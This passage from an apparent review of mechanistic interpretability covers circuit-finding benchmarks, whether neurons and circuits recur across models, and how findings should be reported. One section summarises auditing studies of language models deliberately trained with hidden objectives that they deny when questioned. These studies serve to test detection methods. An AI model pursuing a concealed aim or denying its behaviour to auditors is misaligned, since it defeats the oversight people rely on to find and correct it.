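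A high CPR also doesn't guarantee that a method finds the true edges. Arad and colleagues list results in which one version of EAP-IG has a higher CPR than the matching version of EAP in all eleven combinations of model and task. But on InterpBench, where the circuit is known, that version of EAP-IG scores slightly lower than EAP (0.71 against 0.73). Random choices score 0.44.

In the second track, methods must locate a named variable, such as a city's continent, in the model's activations. If a method has located the continent, copying its value from a prompt about Tokyo into "Paris is on the continent of" should make the model answer "Asia". The score is the share of examples where the model gives the predicted answer.

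The strongest baseline, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns to rotate the activation so that a few coordinates of the rotated vector carry the variable. The two competition entries added nonlinear functions to DAS during training. When the variable was a city's country in Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged 70% across layers, compared with 58% for DAS. Selecting unrotated coordinates of the activation scored 53% and selecting SAE latents scored 50%, so the SAE gave no advantage here. When the variable was the carried digit in an addition, the one entry tested scored 53%, about the same as DAS at 54%.

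Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible nonlinear method, like a powerful probe, might learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the model. The simpler of the two entries did about as well as the more flexible one, so the extra flexibility explains little of the gain. The risk remains, though, because both entries were nonlinear.

### Hidden aims planted on purpose

An auditor of a deployed model usually doesn't know which behaviour to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this harder case. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed would be rated highly by reward models, the automatic graders used in training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do.

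Three teams found the model's aim, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. This is good evidence that access to more than the model's answers helps. But the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the result doesn't show how much the sparse autoencoders contributed.

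*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and don't admit to it when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used only the models' inputs and outputs. Some tools that worked well when tested alone didn't improve the agent's results.

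### Whether planted mechanisms are realistic

Gupta and colleagues compared their models with ordinarily trained ones that perform the same tasks. In the example they show, the two models' weights had similar distributions. When they removed the components that ACDC had rejected, their models' accuracy also changed more like that of ordinary models than compiled models' accuracy did.

However, each InterpBench model performs only one small task, so it has too few features to show superposition. Components outside the circuit should have no effect, but replacing their activations with zeros changed the outputs. The researchers say the built-in circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, though zeroing activations is also an unreliable test. The models' gradients were also unusually small, perhaps because training continued until every intervention gave the right answer.

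Some results don't carry over to ordinary models. EAP-IG and ACDC were about equally good on InterpBench, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a large gap on another task. In the four larger models tested, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Geng and colleagues found that EAP-IG did slightly better, with 98% agreement compared with 95% for ACDC. Faithfulness was also more reliable on InterpBench, where it misranked 9% of pairs with resampling, compared with 18% in the ordinary models. The tasks differ too, so planting the mechanism may not be the only cause of these differences.

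Planted aims raise the same problem. In *AuditBench*, hidden behaviours were easier to uncover in models trained on documents describing them than in models trained on demonstrations. An unwanted aim that arises during ordinary training might resemble either kind of planted aim, or neither.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their small models will also fail on large ones. That is plausible for ACDC, which intervenes on the model directly. But plain EAP may have failed partly because of the small gradients, and so because of how the researchers built the test.

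## Do the findings hold in other models?

A circuit found in GPT-2 small describes one set of weights. Another model could resemble GPT-2 small in its algorithm, its components or its geometry, and a study can find one of these similarities without the others. Two models use the same algorithm on the indirect-object task if both detect the repeated name and suppress it. They have the same components if a head or neuron in one has a counterpart that does the same job in the other. Their geometry is similar if both give similar activations to the same pairs of texts.

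*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) adds further criteria for comparing components across models, such as when a component forms during training and which other components it works with. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the model unchanged, so researchers have to match components by what they do.

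### The same design with a new random seed

The smallest change is to train the same architecture on the same data from different random starting weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this comparison for five versions of GPT-2 medium. For each neuron $i$ in one model, they looked for the neuron $j$ in each other model $m$ whose activations correlated best with it over 100 million tokens. With so many candidates, the best match can be fairly good by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation $\bar\rho$ that remained after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer:

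$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Bigl(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Bigr).$$

A neuron counted as universal if this excess was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) met that threshold. The share was about the same in Pythia 160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Universal neurons usually had clear meanings, such as a single letter, a preceding comma or medical text.

The number of neurons that count as universal depends heavily on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues say that no principled threshold exists. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the method to five GPT-2 small models at three points in training. At the last point, 11.3% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5, and 2.4% passed 0.6. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

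Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing the universal neurons changed the output substantially, which suggests that these neurons matter. Zeroing all the others reportedly changed it very little, which is hard to reconcile with the 23-model neuron study described earlier, in which even the largest Gemma 3 model needed about a fifth of its neurons at each token.

Two models can represent the same things even if few of their neurons match. Suppose one model has a separate neuron for each of 100 independent features, and another mixes all 100 features evenly across 100 neurons. Each neuron's best correlation with a neuron in the other model is then only about 0.1, although both layers contain the same information.

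Attention heads match better across training runs, though less well in the middle layers. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, with 50 runs for most and 5 for the largest. They compared each head's attention pattern with the most similar pattern in the same layer of another run. In an eight-layer model, the average cosine similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The dip in the middle was deeper in models with more layers, and similarity also fell as prompts got longer. Switching the optimiser from Adam to AdamW, which handles weight decay differently, made heads in the deeper models more consistent with almost no effect on prediction quality. A circuit's reproducibility may therefore depend on training choices that circuit studies rarely mention.

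These scores compare where heads attend, but not what they copy. Two heads could attend to the same token and add different information to the residual stream.

The timing of a component's appearance is more regular than its location. Trott examined heads that attend to the previous token in four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained nine times with different random seeds. These heads appeared after roughly 2 billion training tokens in nearly every run, and a single curve explained 95% of the variance in their strength across all runs and sizes. But in the smallest model, the strongest head was in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only attention patterns, so the study doesn't show that these heads had the same function.

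### Later checkpoints and larger models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that an algorithm can persist when the components implementing it change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, they tracked circuits for four simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In Pythia 160M, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped after about 30 billion. Other heads took over this role, and the model's performance on the indirect-object task stayed stable.

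To test whether the algorithm stayed the same, they measured three links in the circuit:

1. from the heads that promote the right name or suppress the wrong one to the output,
2. from the S-inhibition heads to those heads,
3. from the heads that detect repetition to the S-inhibition heads.

For each link in the circuit, ablating the expected heads generally had more than 50% of the effect of ablating all the heads that could influence the same target, and more than 70% for the first link. This percentage didn't shift dramatically after the circuit had formed in any model with 160 million parameters or more.

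Some details differed. Pythia 160M used no duplicate-token heads, while the larger models did. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of repeated words, suppressed the wrong name in the Pythia models, whereas the corresponding heads in GPT-2 small suppress the right one. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

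This is good evidence that models within one family share an algorithm. But all Pythia models were trained on the same data, and Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can learn. Their test also started from a known algorithm. A ratio of 50% confirms that the expected route matters, but the models may also use another route that the test wasn't designed to find.

Fine-tuning a model may also preserve its circuits. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Prakash and colleagues in which fine-tuning strengthened existing mechanisms rather than replacing them.

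A much larger model can do things that small ones can't, so researchers may have no small-model circuit to compare it with. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. When the models had to give the letter of the right answer, Chinchilla scored 68%, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing.

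Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, which has 80 layers with 64 heads each, answers multiple-choice questions. They found that 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks accounted for 80% of the direct positive effect on the correct letter. Some of these heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. They seem to choose the letter using a signal for its position in the list, such as "third item". This explanation was only partly right when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

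The study shows that researchers can apply patching and related methods to a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small. It covers mainly the last steps of the computation, and it doesn't establish that a circuit found in a small model also exists in a large one.

### Another task in the same model

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether GPT-2 medium uses the same circuit components for different tasks. If every task had its own circuit, a catalogue of circuits would soon be as hard to understand as the model itself. The researchers first reproduced the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 medium, with small differences, and then studied a task in which the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one.

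The two circuits contain 32 different heads in total, and 25 of them (78%) occur in both. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, so two random sets the size of these circuits would share about two. In both tasks, the model detects a repeated word and uses it to decide what to copy. The repeated word is the name to avoid in the indirect-object task and the object to look up in the colour task. Three "content gatherer" heads pass on this information in the colour task. Blocking their supposed source lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, close to what guessing among the three colours would give.

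The model did poorly on colours partly because its three inhibition heads spread their signal over right and wrong answers alike. Merullo and colleagues adjusted those heads and one negative mover head to behave as they do in the indirect-object task, which raised accuracy to 93.7%. Later heads then responded as the indirect-object circuit predicts, which matters more than the gain in accuracy because the correction was idealised.

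The circuit for comparing years in GPT-2 small shares almost nothing with the indirect-object circuit, so reuse isn't universal. Overlap is also a poor guide to whether a circuit will work on another circuit's prompts. When Rai and colleagues tested variants of one task, pairs of circuits that worked on each other's prompts had a median edge overlap of 0.54 (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit). Pairs that failed in both directions had an overlap of 0.45.

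### Other model families

Comparing model families changes the training data, tokenizer and architectural details at once. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) looked for a circuit that distinguishes living agents from inanimate causes in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. For example, "The victim was examined by the" should continue with a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" can continue with a thing. The score was the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things.

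They searched each model separately with EAP-IG and kept the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness. Qwen's circuit contained 1.74% of the model's edges, while the others contained 7% to 13%. All four circuits had a similar overall structure. Information about the verb is available early and passes through the first MLP block, later MLP blocks turn it into a preference for people or things, and attention heads mostly move information between positions. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model.

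They then tested each circuit on new material in its own model. The table gives the circuit's accuracy, with the full model's in brackets.

| Model | New sentences, same nouns | Same sentences, proper names | New sentences, proper names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.95 (0.85) | 0.69 (1.00) | 0.05 (0.86) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.70 (0.92) | 0.83 (1.00) | 0.47 (0.84) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.91 (0.89) | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.17 (0.94) |
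| Qwen 3 4B | 0.33 (0.84) | 0.79 (1.00) | 0.52 (0.94) |

When both the sentences and the possible answers changed, all four circuits did much worse than the full models. Circuits that don't generalise within their own models are a weak basis for claims about other models. The shared outline is encouraging, but so coarse that several different algorithms could fit it.

Sparse autoencoders could allow a finer comparison, but *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out that the dictionaries of two models have no built-in correspondence. Researchers can run both models on the same texts and pair the latents that activate together. Nandan and colleagues report that Lan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found significant alignment between the features of different models. Paired latents respond to similar texts, but the models may still use them differently. Two dictionaries for the same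 model can also differ, so any mismatch between models needs to be compared with the mismatch between two dictionaries trained on the same model.

*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* proposes learning a mapping that predicts one model's circuit from another's, and training it on how faithful the predicted circuit is. If this works, the mapping would be useful for finding circuits, but the two models' components could still carry out different steps.

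### Beyond the standard transformer

Most circuit research concerns dense transformers rather than mixture-of-experts models or other architectures. State-space models such as Mamba carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention heads to retrieve it from earlier tokens. Looped models run the same layers several times, so one head could have a different role on each pass. Barez and colleagues list the transfer of findings beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

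*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared how different architectures represent the numbers 0 to 999 in their token embeddings. It looked for periodic patterns, such as one that repeats every ten numbers and so reflects the last digit. All the pretrained models, including transformers, Mamba and older word vectors, had clear spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Counts of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same spikes.

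The spikes don't guarantee that the last digit can be recovered from the embedding. Suppose the embedding of a number is its last digit plus $B$ times its tens digit. With $B = 0.01$, all two-digit numbers ending in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1, and no others do. With $B = 1$, the numbers 19, 28 and 37 all get the value 10, so no probe can reliably recover the ending. The spike at period 10 appears in both cases because the averages for the ten endings are the same distance apart.

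Fu and colleagues found this difference in models of about 300 million parameters that they trained on the same 10 billion tokens. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, linear probes for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer and 78 on Gated DeltaNet, which, like Mamba, carries information forward in a running state. The probes scored at chance on an LSTM, an older recurrent network, even though its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. Adding residual connections to the LSTM raised the score above chance. Replacing every number in the training text with a randomly drawn one preserved a transformer's spikes but reduced the probes' scores to chance.

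The useful form of the code also appears in very large models, up to 671 billion parameters, some of them mixtures of experts. But these tests use the embeddings before any attention or expert layer processes them. They show that different architectures can store a similar feature, but not that those architectures add numbers in the same way. The neuron surveys described earlier cover neurons inside the experts of mixture-of-experts models. None of these comparisons includes a looped model.

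### Universality and the Platonic hypothesis

*Zoom In* proposed the universality hypothesis, that similar features and circuits form in different models. If a strong form of it is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and use it to identify the parts of each new model. If the hypothesis is mostly false, they would have to study every model from scratch.

Findings about individual neurons do not always hold in other models, even when only the random seed changes. There is better evidence that models solve simple tasks by similar steps. Induction heads are the clearest example. According to Trott, they form at similar points in training and tend to have similar relative depths in models of various sizes. Trott suggests that they recur because tracking earlier tokens directly helps with predicting the next one. This explanation gives no reason to expect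 the same regularity for abstract concepts or rare behaviours. Even for modular addition, researchers disagree about whether small networks learn one algorithm or several.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when some models process text and others images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Much of the evidence comes from similarity scores such as CKA (centered kernel alignment), which measures whether pairs of inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other.

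*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that these scores can rise with model size even if the representations are unrelated. For $n$ inputs and activations of width $d$, the CKA score expected by chance grows roughly with $d/n$, so wider models look more alike. Depth also raises the scores because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and the number of pairs grows from 144 for two 12-layer models to 6,400 for two 80-layer models.

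Their correction shuffles the inputs of one model, which pairs its activation for one text with the other model's activation for a different text. Repeating this many times shows what scores chance can produce. If scores from shuffled data rarely exceed 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. When researchers choose the best pair of layers, they make the same selection in the shuffled data.

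After this correction, the trend towards global similarity largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours, but not on the distances to those neighbours. Neighbour overlap is much less affected by width, because the overlap expected by chance between two lists of $k$ neighbours is $k/(n-1)$, or about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that these measures differ both in scale and in what they compare, so the contrast doesn't simply separate local from global similarity.

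The correction also matters for comparisons between seeds. Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more stable than the attention heads that write to it, but they measured the stream with CKA on 100 prompts and the heads with cosine similarity. The finding is plausible, since different heads can produce similar combined outputs, but the two scores are not on the same scale.

Two models could agree perfectly on which concepts are neighbours and still use different mechanisms. For example, both could represent Dallas close to Houston, but when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one might first identify Texas and then produce Austin, while the other might retrieve Austin directly.

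### Few models and chosen prompts

Researchers test models whose weights are public and that fit on their hardware, and several of these often share a developer, training data or design. Finding a mechanism in four related models is weaker evidence that most language models have it than finding it in four models drawn at random. Four random models would provide fairly good evidence, because if half of all models had the mechanism, all four would have it only about 6% of the time.

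Studies typically test a narrow range of models and tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines six tasks in Gemma, Llama, Qwen and OLMo models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The planned test of *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, covers six model families but no model larger than 2.8 billion parameters. It uses two tasks, identifying indirect objects and comparing years, for which researchers had already found readable circuits in GPT-2 small. Developers of the strongest models rarely give outsiders access to the weights, and few developers release intermediate checkpoints or versions of a model trained from different random seeds.

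Researchers select prompts in a similar way. Punzo and colleagues kept only the sentence pairs that each model handled correctly, 45% to 50% of those tested, and searched for circuits on pairs with a clear margin. Lieberum and colleagues used six exam topics on which Chinchilla did especially well. This selection makes sense when looking for a mechanism, since a model that fails a task may have no mechanism for it. But the results don't show how the model processes the remaining prompts, or how often it uses the mechanism on ordinary text.

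Automatic methods let researchers search each new model for circuits instead of assuming that earlier findings generalise, but only if the model's weights are accessible. A single run of *CircuitKIT* takes between about one and a half and six minutes. Trott argues that comparing thousands of the resulting circuits would still require a theory of which differences matter.

### What a report should state

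Before anyone extends a result to another model, the report should give at least the following information:

- the exact models, including size, training stage and number of seeds, and which of them share training data
- how the researchers wrote and filtered the prompts, and what share they discarded
- whether the claim concerns the algorithm, the components or the geometry
- the score expected by chance and, where possible, the score between two seeds of the same model
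- the models, tasks and prompt variants on which the finding failed
- a result in a new model that would count against the claim

A statement of the finding about the indirect-object circuit in Pythia could read: "In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on the same data, the same three steps account for most of the measured effect at nearly all checkpoints after the circuit forms, although the attention heads that perform them change. We used 70 template sentences and one seed per size. A model that still chose the right name after we disabled its repetition detectors would count against the claim." A reader could then see that the result gives some reason to look for the same steps in a larger Pythia model, but very little reason to expect the same heads. It also gives very little reason to assume anything about how a commercial chatbot keeps track of people in a long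 conversation.
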